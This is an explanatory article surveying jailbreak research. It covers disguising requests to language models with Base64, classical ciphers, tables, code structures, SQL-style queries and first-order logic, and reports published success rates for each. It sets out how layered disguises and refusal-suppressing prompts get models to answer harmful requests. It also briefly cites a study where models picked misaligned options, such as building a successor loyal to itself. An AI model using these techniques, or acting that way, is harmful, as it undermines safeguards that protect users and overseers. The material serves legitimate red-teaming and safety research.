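# Jailbreaks that use encodings, unusual text structures and language games, and what they show about how language models learn to refuse

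## How models learn to refuse, and what a disguised request is

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn down some requests. A user who asks for help with a burglary, for example, will normally get a short reply declining to help, which researchers call a refusal. From 2023 onward, experiments showed that refusal can depend on how the user writes the request. Some models that declined a request in plain English answered it when it was written in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), inside a table, or in the spelling of a children's word game.

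A disguised request has the same meaning as the original request but a different written form. Developers care about such requests because each one that works exposes a gap in a safeguard. They also help show what a model has learned about refusing. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in cipher, it either never learned a general rule against helping or learned one and fails to apply it. The pattern of its failures is evidence about which explanation is right.

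### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model first learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers run the model over enormous quantities of writing and adjust it to give a higher probability to whichever token comes next. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Some of the writing is inevitably harmful, as *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out, so developers train the model further before releasing it.

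Few developers publish what goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and program code from GitHub 7%; most of the rest was mathematics. The team kept only web pages in English and threw out any with too many symbols or too few letters. The mix still contains a good deal besides ordinary prose, including source code in many programming languages, papers in the typesetting language LaTeX, and tables from the PDFs, which the team converted to HTML.

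After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers teach it to answer by collecting prompts, pairing them with good replies, and training the model to produce similar replies. Safety training works in much the same way, except that some of the prompts are harmful and the good reply to those is a refusal. Many developers also have people or another model compare replies, then train the model toward the preferred ones.

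Safety training can be part of instruction tuning, although most discussions treat it as a separate stage. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 instruction prompts, of which 110,295, or about 5%, came from three safety collections. Not all of these prompts call for a refusal. A further round, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, took about 10% of its prompts from the same collections. The last round, reinforcement learning, used general chat, mathematics and code. Adding safety data can lower a model's scores on ability tests, at least at this scale. When the team tried adding eight kinds of data to a base mix on the earlier Olmo 2, safety data gave the lowest average score, 27.0 against 29.0 for the base mix alone.

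Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, with about one safety prompt for every 35,000 pretraining documents. The safety data is also less varied. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) observe in *How I Aligned Your Model* that it is mostly in English, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) thought, in *Jailbroken*, that the safety training of the models they tested probably included nothing as unnatural as Base64. A model can therefore learn to handle a form of writing during pretraining without ever being trained to refuse requests written in it.

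Pretraining also shapes how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on multiple-choice scenarios, such as one in which an AI system could design its successor to be loyal to itself. After post-training on the Olmo 3 data, an ordinary model picked the misaligned option in 34% to 41% of cases, depending on the standing instructions in the prompt. A model whose earlier training had included extra documents about well-behaved AI systems picked it in 9% to 14%. These scenarios don't test whether a model declines a user's harmful request, but the result is a reason to doubt that safety training is the only source of a model's conduct.

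### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack using two prompts. The first, P, requests something the developers trained the model to refuse, such as advice on vandalising a road sign. The attacker sends a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. If P′ succeeds, it is a jailbreak. Under this definition, the attacker uses an ordinary chat window and cannot see the model's internals or training data, or change the developer's standing instructions or the earlier messages. The attacker can, however, try one P′ after another and learn from the replies.

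Jailbreaks include much more than disguised requests. A prompt that asks the model to play an unscrupulous character is also a jailbreak if it works, even though its text may be plain English. In the survey by Yi and colleagues, most disguised requests would fall under "prompt rewriting", which means putting the request into another natural or non-natural language. The survey lists this as one of three broad approaches for attackers who cannot see inside the model. The other two are wrapping the request in a ready-made scenario or template and having a second language model write the prompt.

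Wei and colleagues sorted the reply to each attempt into one of three outcomes. A reply is a refusal if it declines to engage with the harmful content, even if the model goes on to answer some harmless part of the message. It is a harmful answer if it does not decline and is both harmful and on topic for P. Every other reply is unclear, including replies from a model that could not make out P′ and replies that miss the point, such as a bath bomb recipe given in response to a request about a real bomb. The researchers did not grade harmful answers for accuracy.

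From these labels comes the standard measure, the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that receive a harmful, on-topic answer}}{\text{harmful requests tested}}$$

The attack success rate includes unclear replies in its denominator, and disguised requests can produce many of them. Suppose that 200 harmful requests in cipher produce 30 harmful answers, 90 refusals and 80 muddled replies. The attack success rate is 15%, but the model refused only 45% of the requests. Much of the apparent safety comes from the model's failure to read the cipher, and a model that read it better might refuse those 80 requests or might answer them. The rate also depends on who labels the replies. Wei and colleagues read and labelled the replies themselves, while Neuwinger and colleagues, like many recent researchers, used another language model.

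### One sentence in four forms

A harmless sentence is enough to show what disguise does to a text. In plain form it reads:

> Where is the library?

A Caesar shift of three replaces each letter with the one three places further on in the alphabet:

> Zkhuh lv wkh oleudub?

A cipher is a reversible rule that replaces or rearranges letters or words. Ciphers belong with encodings, which are fixed, reversible ways of writing text in other symbols, such as Morse code.

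The same sentence can sit in a cell of a table:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visitor's question | Where is the library? |

Here the request is disguised by writing it in an uncommon text structure, meaning a layout other than ordinary prose. Graphs, flowcharts and program code can also disguise a request.

Ubbi Dubbi, a game that American children know from television, puts "ub" before every vowel sound:

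> Whubere ubis thube lubibrubaruby?

Ubbi Dubbi and Pig Latin are language games, which alter words by a rule so that the original words can be recovered. Anyone can create a custom language game by making up a new rule and explaining it in the prompt.

To a person, the Caesar version still resembles the original because it has four words of the same lengths and ends with a question mark. Very little of that resemblance reaches the model. Software first splits the text into tokens and passes the model a list of numbers, one for each token. The available tokens are chosen by counting which strings of characters appear often in ordinary text, so common words tend to have their own token. In the web text that Ettinger and colleagues prepared, 36.5 trillion bytes became 8.14 trillion tokens, or about four and a half characters per token. "Where is the library?" probably makes five tokens. Nobody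 writes "oleudub", so the software splits it into fragments whose numbers have nothing to do with the number for "library". The model can connect the two lists only if it learned how during training, presumably from pages that explain or use such ciphers.

The table, by contrast, keeps the sentence's words, and so nearly the same tokens, but changes the text around them. If a model refuses a request in prose and answers it in a table, unfamiliar tokens cannot be the explanation. Ubbi Dubbi is closer to the cipher because it breaks up every word, though parts of the original spelling remain.

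### Two hypotheses and an open question

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. Under the first, mismatched generalization, a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining is broad enough to teach a large model to follow instructions in Base64, but safety training contains no Base64, so the model responds "without safety considerations". On this account, a disguised request can work without trickery or persuasion if it is written in a form that the model can handle and that the safety examples left out.

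Their second explanation is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. In one test, Wei and colleagues told models to begin their reply with a cheerful agreement. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a greeting instead. They suggest that the model obeys because the instruction looks harmless, and that a refusal is then unlikely to follow the agreement. The difference is only about five requests, and Claude v1.3, from Anthropic, gave no harmful answers in either condition.

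Translation is a mild disguise that changes every word but keeps the request, so it can help test the first hypothesis. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and made versions in about 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct answered none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translated versions. This is much as mismatched generalization would predict for a model whose developers had filtered its web training data for English. Other models did not show this pattern. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B answered 0.5% or less in both English and translation, and Llama-3.3-70B answered more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). The comparison is slightly inexact because the translated versions also substitute new harmful terms. GPT-OSS-20B achieved its low rate while also refusing 32% of the harmless counterparts, although human reviewers thought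 some of those were less harmless than their labels indicated.

Some models show gaps between forms of writing and others show almost none, and the hypotheses alone do not explain why. Wei and colleagues could test them only from outside because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary. Researchers who fine-tune open models can intervene more directly. It remains unclear whether refusal is triggered by the wording of a request, its meaning, or the start of the model's own reply.

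If refusal depends on wording, safety training has tied it to the kinds of token sequences found in safety examples. A request rewritten to look different enough from those examples should then get an answer, however well the model understands it, and developers would have to add refusal examples for one format after another. If refusal depends on meaning, the model infers what the user wants and declines when that is harmful. A disguise should then fail against any model that can understand the disguised request, and the remaining cases should mostly be unclear replies.

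The third possibility is that a disguise works by making the model less likely to open its reply with an apology. A reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that begins with agreement tends to continue as help. Wei and colleagues saw a hint of this in their Base64 tests, where an encoded request worked better if the model also had to encode its reply. More recent evidence comes from diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. In two such models, *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) identifies a small vocabulary typical of refusals ("sorry", "cannot", "unable") and another typical of unsafe answers ("Sure", "Here"). Its proposed safeguard acts only on the first eight positions of the reply during the first eight passes. These vocabularies are weak evidence that the opening words cause the refusal,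 since a model whose refusal was already determined by the meaning of the request would also begin with "sorry".

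## Requests written in encodings and ciphers

If a model can't read an encoding or cipher, its response to a request written that way doesn't show whether refusal depends on wording. Experimenters therefore have to check both whether the model can read the request and how it responds.

### How the common schemes work

Engineers use Base64 to send data through systems built for plain text, such as email. Computers store data as bytes, or groups of eight binary digits (bits), and many bytes don't correspond to any printable character. Base64 rewrites the data using 64 characters that nearly every system accepts: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out an internet standard for it.

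The word "Hi" takes up two bytes. To encode it in Base64, software joins the bytes' bits into one string, cuts the string into groups of six bits instead of eight, and looks up each group in a numbered list of 64 characters. In that list, A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits are 52 to 61, and two symbols are 62 and 63.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | H, i |
| Byte values | 72, 105 |
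| The same values in bits | 01001000 01101001 |
| Bits regrouped in sixes, with two zeros added at the end | 010010 000110 100100 |
| Each group as a number | 18, 6, 36 |
| Characters from the list | S, G, k |
| Padded to four characters | SGk= |

Three bytes fill four groups of six exactly, so Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. "Hi" is one byte short, and the equals sign makes up the missing character. "Where is the library?" has 21 characters and needs no padding:

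> V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIGxpYnJhcnk/

Because the regrouping cuts across letter boundaries, a word's encoding depends on where the word starts. The lowercase word "library" encoded by itself is "bGlicmFyeQ==", which appears nowhere in the encoded sentence. A model therefore can't handle Base64 by memorising one string for each word.

The classical ciphers are simpler. A Caesar shift can be of any size from 1 to 25. Internet users call the shift of 13 ROT13, and applying it twice restores the original, because 13 and 13 make 26. Atbash swaps the first letter of the alphabet with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on:

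> Dsviv rh gsv oryizib?

Morse code writes each letter as dots and dashes. "Hi" becomes ".... ..", which doesn't show that the H was a capital. Some experiments also replace each character with its number in the ASCII standard, which is 72 for "H" and 105 for "i". Anyone with a reference table can decode all of these by hand, so they offer very little secrecy. A jailbreak doesn't need secrecy from the model, because the model has to understand the request to answer it.

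### Where a model learns to read them

Web pages and source code contain a lot of Base64, articles about codes explain Caesar shifts with examples, and users of online message boards have long written in ROT13. A model will predict such passages better if it has learned the rules of these encodings.

Shift ciphers provide the best evidence that the ability to decode ciphers comes from web text. All 25 shifts take the same skill, counting along the alphabet, so difficulty can't easily explain why a model can decode some and not others. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that the most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13. The study tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences at every shift, with prompts that named the shift and gave one example. GPT-4 got 82% right at shift 1 and 76% at shift 3, but only 2% at shift 2. It stayed below 3% at every shift except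 the three common ones. At shift 8, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent", which is nearly good English but unrelated to the original.

GPT-4's accuracy doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is on the web. ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts 1 and 3. *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of pages from C4, since ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in text about ciphers. GPT-4's accuracy on ROT13 also fell from 51% for probable sentences to 13% for improbable ones. It evidently decoded partly by guessing what the text was likely to be, so it could misread an unusual request in a cipher that it handled well enough for ordinary sentences.

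Writing out the work helps models decode ciphers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B all decoded shift ciphers much better when prompted to go one letter at a time, though still far from perfectly. OpenAI's o1 produces a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 decoded the rare shift of 12 about as well as ROT13 on easy sentences. On harder sentences it still did better at ROT13, and it generally used far more tokens on shift 12. The familiarity of the cipher still affected o1, though less than it had affected GPT-4.

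An invented cipher doesn't appear on any web page, so the user has to teach it in the prompt by stating the rule, giving examples, or both. Models can learn some tasks this way without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the alphabet, and almost none of them can have appeared in any model's training data. Yet the type of network behind language models can, in principle, decode unfamiliar ciphers. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), a network trained on ciphers inferred new letter mappings from the examples in its prompt, and could often decode letters that the examples had not included.

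General-purpose chatbots only later became able to use invented ciphers. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a random alphabet did not work even with more than ten examples, and concludes that the models relied on ciphers from their pretraining data. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught random letter mappings to models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the prompt. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) likewise reports that newer models can learn an invented mapping from the prompt alone, where GPT-4 had produced gibberish.

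### Combining transformations

Base64, Atbash and the rest have a common mathematical form. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, defines an invertible string transformation as a fixed rule $f$ for rewriting text, together with a second rule $f^{-1}$ that undoes it. For any text $s$,

$$f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$$

The definition allows small losses, such as capital letters in Morse code. Huang's catalogue of 20 transformations includes the classical ciphers and Base64, as well as writing the text backwards, tripling every vowel, and wrapping the text in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

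Because every step can be undone, steps can follow one another. A composition of three transformations, and its inverse, look like this:

$$g(s) = f_3(f_2(f_1(s))) \qquad g^{-1}(t) = f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(t)))$$

A Caesar shift of three turns "Hi" into "Kl", reversing that gives "lK", and encoding the result in Base64 gives "bEs=". To decode it, a reader undoes the Base64, reverses the letters, and then shifts each one back by three. The order of the steps usually matters. If Base64 comes first, followed by the shift and the reversal, "Hi" becomes "=nJV".

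With 20 transformations to choose from at each step, the number of ordered sequences of one, two or three steps is

$$20 + 20^2 + 20^3 = 20 + 400 + 8{,}000 = 8{,}420$$

This count somewhat overstates the number of useful schemes, because it includes sequences such as Atbash followed by Atbash, which returns the original text, and some orders that make little sense. Base64, for instance, destroys the word boundaries that a word-by-word rule needs, so Huang applied it only after rules of that kind. Thousands of workable sequences remain, too many for anyone to write refusal examples for each by hand. A developer could generate examples automatically, just as an attacker can generate disguises. The count doesn't show whether safety training on some schemes would carry over to the others.

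### Base64 against GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

Wei and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these disguises with other kinds of jailbreak. They chose requests that should have been hard to get past the models, because developers had used examples like these to guide safety training. Sixteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted another 16 from Anthropic's records of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

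The team put all 32 requests to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo using 30 methods, one of which was simply to send the request unchanged. They also tried each method on a harmless prompt. Altogether they labelled 2,970 replies by hand, since a program could easily have misjudged replies that were themselves encoded or full of spelling errors. The results for four of the methods were:

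| Form of the request | GPT-4: harmful answer | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: harmful answer | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of letters) | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

When the 32 requests were written in Base64 and the prompts also asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 and Claude to 12. In plain English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude to none. The difference between Base64 and plain English is too large to be an accident of the small sample, though the two models differed by only one request.

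These results only partly support mismatched generalization. Almost none of the Base64 replies were unclear, so both models could evidently read the requests. GPT-4 refused 66% of them and Claude 56%, whereas both should have answered nearly all of them if safety training had no effect on Base64 requests. Some of what the models learned from ordinary refusal examples therefore carried over to Base64, but not reliably.

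ROT13 looks much safer mostly because the models couldn't read it. GPT-4 gave an intelligible response, either a refusal or a harmful answer, to only 12 of the 32 requests, and five of those were harmful. Twelve responses are too few for a firm comparison with Base64.

Wei and colleagues also combined Base64 with two tactics based on competing objectives, one that dictated the start of the reply and one that ruled out the usual refusal phrases. The rate of harmful answers rose to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude. A single prompt can therefore exploit both weaknesses, and evidence for one hypothesis does not count against the other.

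### Holding a conversation in cipher

Yuan and colleagues went further and tried to hold the whole exchange in cipher. In their test framework, CipherChat, the prompt began with an explanation of the cipher and an instruction to converse in it. Next came three example exchanges in cipher with unsafe replies, followed by the harmful request. An ordinary program deciphered the model's answer. The requests covered 11 safety domains, including crime, insults, privacy and mental health, with 199 in each. The team took them from a Chinese safety test and translated them into English so they could test in both languages.

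The team measured two rates that are easy to confuse. The validity rate is the share of replies that are natural and relevant to the request, and shows whether a model can converse in the cipher. Human reviewers judged it on 50 replies for each cipher. The unsafety rate is the share of all replies, valid or not, that are harmful. GPT-4 itself graded the replies for harm, and its grades matched human judgements 96.3% of the time when the team checked them on the crimes domain.

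The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave these results for that domain in English. The last column shows the results when the team replaced the three unsafe examples with harmless ones.

| Cipher | Validity rate | Unsafety rate | Unsafety rate with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Morse code | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar shift of three | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
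| ASCII codes | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |

Atbash is no more complicated than a Caesar shift, so GPT-4 probably struggles with it because it rarely appears in web text. Morse has the lowest unsafety rate of the other three, again partly because some of the replies were invalid. If none of the invalid replies counted as unsafe, about 64% of the valid Morse replies were harmful, close to the figure for ASCII.

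The enciphered examples complicate the interpretation because they taught GPT-4 the cipher and also showed it harmful requests getting harmful answers. As a control, Yuan and colleagues gave it the same kind of unsafe examples in plain English, and only 1.0% of its replies were harmful, so bad examples were not enough by themselves. With Morse and Caesar, a substantial share of replies stayed harmful even when the examples were innocent, as one would expect if safety training hadn't fully covered those ciphers. With ASCII codes, which GPT-4 could read perfectly well, it nearly always behaved safely when the examples were innocent. The 68.3% figure for ASCII is therefore poor evidence that a change of symbols can defeat refusal by itself.

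A model that can read a cipher doesn't always answer harmful requests written in it. In Chinese, GPT-4 gave valid replies 98% of the time in each of two character codes, which the team labels UTF and Unicode, but its unsafety rate was 46.2% in UTF and 10.7% in Unicode. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII codes 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. Mismatched generalization alone doesn't explain why the gap between capability and safety is wide for one code and narrow or absent for another. It also doesn't easily explain why SelfCipher, which keeps the text in plain English and merely tells the model that it is in code, worked about as well on GPT-4 as the real ciphers.

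Single, well-known ciphers seem to have become less effective on later models. Huang and colleagues tried 11 published encodings of HarmBench requests on five models from 2024, and counted a request as successful if any of the 11 worked. Success rates ranged from 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 39.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. In 2023, Base64 alone had a success rate about as high as the top of that range. The comparison isn't exact, because the requests were different and the later grading was stricter, with human reviewers rejecting vague or factually wrong answers.

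Huang found much the same when testing the 20 transformations one at a time, as few of them worked well. But on every model, far more requests got a harmful answer under at least one transformation than under the best single one. Some of that increase comes from having 20 tries. The rest suggests that the transformations expose somewhat different gaps, so a developer who closes one gap can't assume the others are closed.

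Professional testers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers working against deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the reply.

### Answering without writing out a decoding

When a model first translates a cipher into English, the plain request appears in its own output, where safety training on English text can take effect. In early trials, Yuan and colleagues found that models often translated cipher text when given no instructions. It therefore matters whether a model can go straight from an enciphered question to an enciphered answer.

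In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) showed that at least one model can answer questions written in code without first decoding them. They asked Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, harmless questions in code and told it to reply in code without decoding anything. It answered that the sky is blue and that the capital of France is Paris. Asked what year the Second World War ended, it gave the right year but began its reply with "Yes", as if the question had been whether the war ended at all. The smallest model in the same family produced only a repeated scrap of text. Llama-3.1-405B has no hidden reasoning stage in which to translate, so it must connect the code to its meaning within the network's own computation.

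The network may answer without first reconstructing the English sentence internally. It might connect the coded text to its meaning more directly, or recognise only part of the question. These questions are easy to answer from fragments, and a model that recognised only "capital" and "France" could still answer correctly. A partial reading might also explain the stray "Yes". Questions with surprising answers, in which every word matters, would be a stronger test.

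Goldstein and colleagues also tracked how strongly each successive layer of the model favoured the number codes needed for an enciphered reply, and found a sharp rise in the last layers. They take this to mean that a capable model puts its answer into code at a late stage. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used a single yes-or-no question. It is mainly evidence about how the model writes in code, and much less about how it reads code.

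Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *ICL CIPHERS*. They took standard tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive, and replaced some of the words with unrelated ones. In one version, they always replaced a given word with the same substitute, such as "apple" for "school", so a reader could in principle work out the rule. In the other, they chose a new random substitute for each occurrence, so there was no rule to work out. The model had to give only the answer, without writing out any decoding.

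With 20 examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the consistent rule and 64.7% under the random one. The gap was usually smaller on other tasks and models, but accuracy was nearly always higher under the consistent rule. Since both rules were equally disruptive, the models must have made some use of the consistent rule itself.

Fang and colleagues then examined which words the same Llama model predicted at each point in the text. As consistent replacements accumulated, its later layers came to predict the substitute word more strongly than the original. Random replacements produced no such trend. They call this weak evidence that the model deciphers the text internally. The model learned to predict "apple" where English would have "school", but reading the cipher requires turning "apple" back into "school".

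## Requests placed in unusual text structures and word games

Unlike a cipher, a table or diagram can leave a request in plain English. It changes the model's task to completing a document in which the request is one of the entries.

### Completing a form instead of answering a question

A user who wants to bake bread can simply ask how. The user can also give the model a half-empty table and ask it to fill in the rest:

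| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Baking bread |
| Ingredients | |
| Steps | |

The completed table would contain the same recipe as a direct answer, but the request isn't worded as a question, and a natural reply begins with a table row rather than with a word like "Sure" or "Sorry". If a model refuses the question but completes the table, its refusals can't depend only on what the request means. The result doesn't show whether the wording of the request or the opening of the reply matters more.

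Li, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *StructuralSleight*, tested twelve layouts of this kind, which they call uncommon text-organization structures. Such a text branches or nests instead of running in a line, follows the rules of some notation, and labels its contents by type. Their harmless example is a tree of the steps in baking a cake. A version for bread might read:

> (Bake_Bread (Make_Dough (Weigh_Flour) (Add_Yeast)) (Bake (Heat_Oven) (Put_Loaf_In)))

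The brackets show that weighing the flour is part of making the dough, which is part of baking the bread.

### Twelve structures and six models

Li and colleagues wrote one template for each structure, with a slot for the request and blanks for the details. They put each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into every template and sent the results to six models, for a total of 37,440 prompts. The requests stayed in plain words. When the team sent a subset of the requests directly, no model gave a harmful answer.

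The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three structures in each group:

| Group | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 2.0 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures (tree, graph, data dictionary) | 79% | 2% | 32% | 13% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Logical structures (mind map, flowchart, sequence diagram) | 71% | 0.6% | 16% | 8% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tables (HTML, LaTeX, Markdown) | 62% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
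| Code and markup (Python class, JSON, XML) | 56% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 0.6% | 11% |
| All twelve | 67% | 4% | 16% | 7% | 0.4% | 5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo completed most of the forms, but Claude 3 Opus almost never did. Its highest rate for any structure was 1.7%, or nine of 520 requests, for the Python class. Opus was much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo and could certainly read a table, so its refusals must have carried over to these layouts. The results can't show whether Anthropic had trained it on structured requests or whether it had learned to refuse requests in prose and generalized to other formats.

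If mismatched generalization explained the differences between structures, the rarest layouts should have worked best. GPT-4o's results partly fit that prediction. Its rate of harmful answers was 0% for XML and 3% for HTML tables, which are both very common on the web, and 38% for graphs written out as text. However, Python classes had the highest rate of the twelve structures on four of the six models, even though they are also very common in training data. Each structure had only one template, so a template's phrasing may have mattered as much as its layout.

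### Adding layers of disguise

A model could still recognise the request inside the form, because it was in plain words. Li and colleagues therefore disguised the request as well. Five of the added disguises rewrote its letters or words, for instance by replacing each letter with its position in the alphabet. A sixth buried the form-filling among a series of harmless tasks. Finally, the team combined a structure, a rewriting of the letters and the series of tasks in one prompt. On the smaller subset of AdvBench, the most effective versions they found gave these success rates:

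| Model | Structure only | One added layer | Two added layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude 2.0 | 22% | 98% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 82% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 92% | 44% |

The first added layer did more than open a second, separate route past the model's training. In another test on GPT-4o, a graph alone succeeded 37.7% of the time and a rewriting of the letters alone 7.5%. If the two worked independently, and a request got through whenever either one succeeded, the combined rate would be

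$$1 - (1 - 0.377)(1 - 0.075) \approx 0.42$$

The best combination on the full set reached 94.6%. Choosing the best of many combinations makes the comparison generous, but the gap is large. Li and colleagues argue that the structure gives the model a task to complete while the rewriting makes the harmful words harder to detect.

Which rewriting worked depended heavily on the model. When requests were placed in a data structure, writing them in the byte codes of GB18030, a Chinese character standard, succeeded 96% of the time on Claude 2.0 and 2% of the time on Claude 3 Opus. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters succeeded 73% of the time on Claude 3 Opus and 0.2% of the time on Llama 3 70B. Some of the low rates may come from models that couldn't decode the text, since the published rates don't separate refusals from muddled replies.

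The second added layer helped no model and sharply reduced the success rate on three. Li and colleagues put this down to complexity. A disguised request succeeds only if the model both understands it and then agrees to answer:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{understands})$$

Each layer may make the model more likely to answer a request it understands, but it also adds a step the model can get wrong, which makes the model less likely to understand the request at all. Suppose that with one layer, a model understands 90% of requests and answers 90% of those, for a success rate of 81%. If another layer cuts understanding to 25%, the success rate falls to about 24%, even if the model answers nearly every request it understands.

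Complexity is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Li and colleagues used the series of harmless tasks as the only added layer, Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus refused most of the requests, and the success rate on Opus was never above 4%. On GPT-4o, it was at least 85%. So the models that lost the most from the full combination were the ones that already refused most requests using one of its parts alone. They may have recognised a familiar kind of trick, in which case the extra disguise would have been a warning sign as well as making the request harder to process.

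Replies to such prompts are hard to grade because the harmful content may be scattered over the nodes of a graph. To check their automatic judge, Li and colleagues hand-labelled 520 of GPT-4's replies, choosing heavily disguised prompts to make the test difficult. When instructed to extract the content before scoring it, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 455 replies (87.5%). With a standard grading prompt, it agreed on 78.5%. An error rate of one in eight makes differences of a few points unreliable, but it can't explain the change on Claude 3 Opus from 0% to 82% and then down to 20%.

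### Database queries and formal logic

A database query also splits a request into fields. In SQL, the usual language for such queries, a programmer might write:

> SELECT baking_time FROM recipes WHERE name = 'bread'

In English, this means "How long does bread take to bake?" *Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as the database. Its method, QueryAttack, extracts from a request the information wanted, the thing it concerns and a harmless-sounding category it might belong to. It then arranges the three in the style of SQL, a web address or one of seven programming languages. The words remain readable, but the sentence that connected them is gone. The model has to rebuild that sentence, with the help of an explanation and examples in the prompt, and it replies in ordinary English.

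Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the maximum score for harm. On AdvBench, the best single style had a success rate of 82% on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 gave harmful answers to half of 50 requests when the team could use any of the styles.

They also tested a defence in which the model had to identify the three parts of the query, restate the query in ordinary language, and only then respond. The attack's success rate on 50 requests fell from 92% to 28% on GPT-4 and from 100% to 36% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only from 82% to 76% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 could evidently understand the queries, and it refused far more often after restating them. The plain wording may have triggered refusals that the original query did not. The instruction to analyse the request may also have made the model more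 careful, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Formal logic removes still more of the ordinary sentence. In first-order logic, a notation for exact statements about objects and their properties, "there is a recipe for bread" becomes

$$\exists x\,(\text{Recipe}(x) \land \text{For}(x, \text{bread}))$$

or "there is some x such that x is a recipe and x is for bread". Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Jailbreak*, rewrote the 100 harmful requests of a test set called JailbreakBench in this way. The telling words survive as labels inside the formula, but the grammar of a request is gone. The model has to work out both what the formula describes and that the user wants it done.

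On the first attempt, six models gave harmful answers to an average of 42% of the logical versions and 1% of the originals, as judged by GPT-4. The prompts also presented the request as academic work on semantics, which could have affected the results, so the team removed one part of the prompt at a time. On GPT-4o-mini, with up to five attempts per request and a Llama model as judge, the full prompt had a success rate of 85%. The rate was 75% for the formula without the academic framing and 1% for the framing with the request in plain English, so nearly all of the effect came from the formula.

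The method depends on the model's ability to read the notation. In Chinese, the small Llama 3 8B produced no recognisable refusals within five attempts, yet the Llama judge found harmful answers to only 48% of the requests. *Logic Jailbreak* attributes the gap to small models misreading the formulas and answering a different question.

### Hiding only the key word

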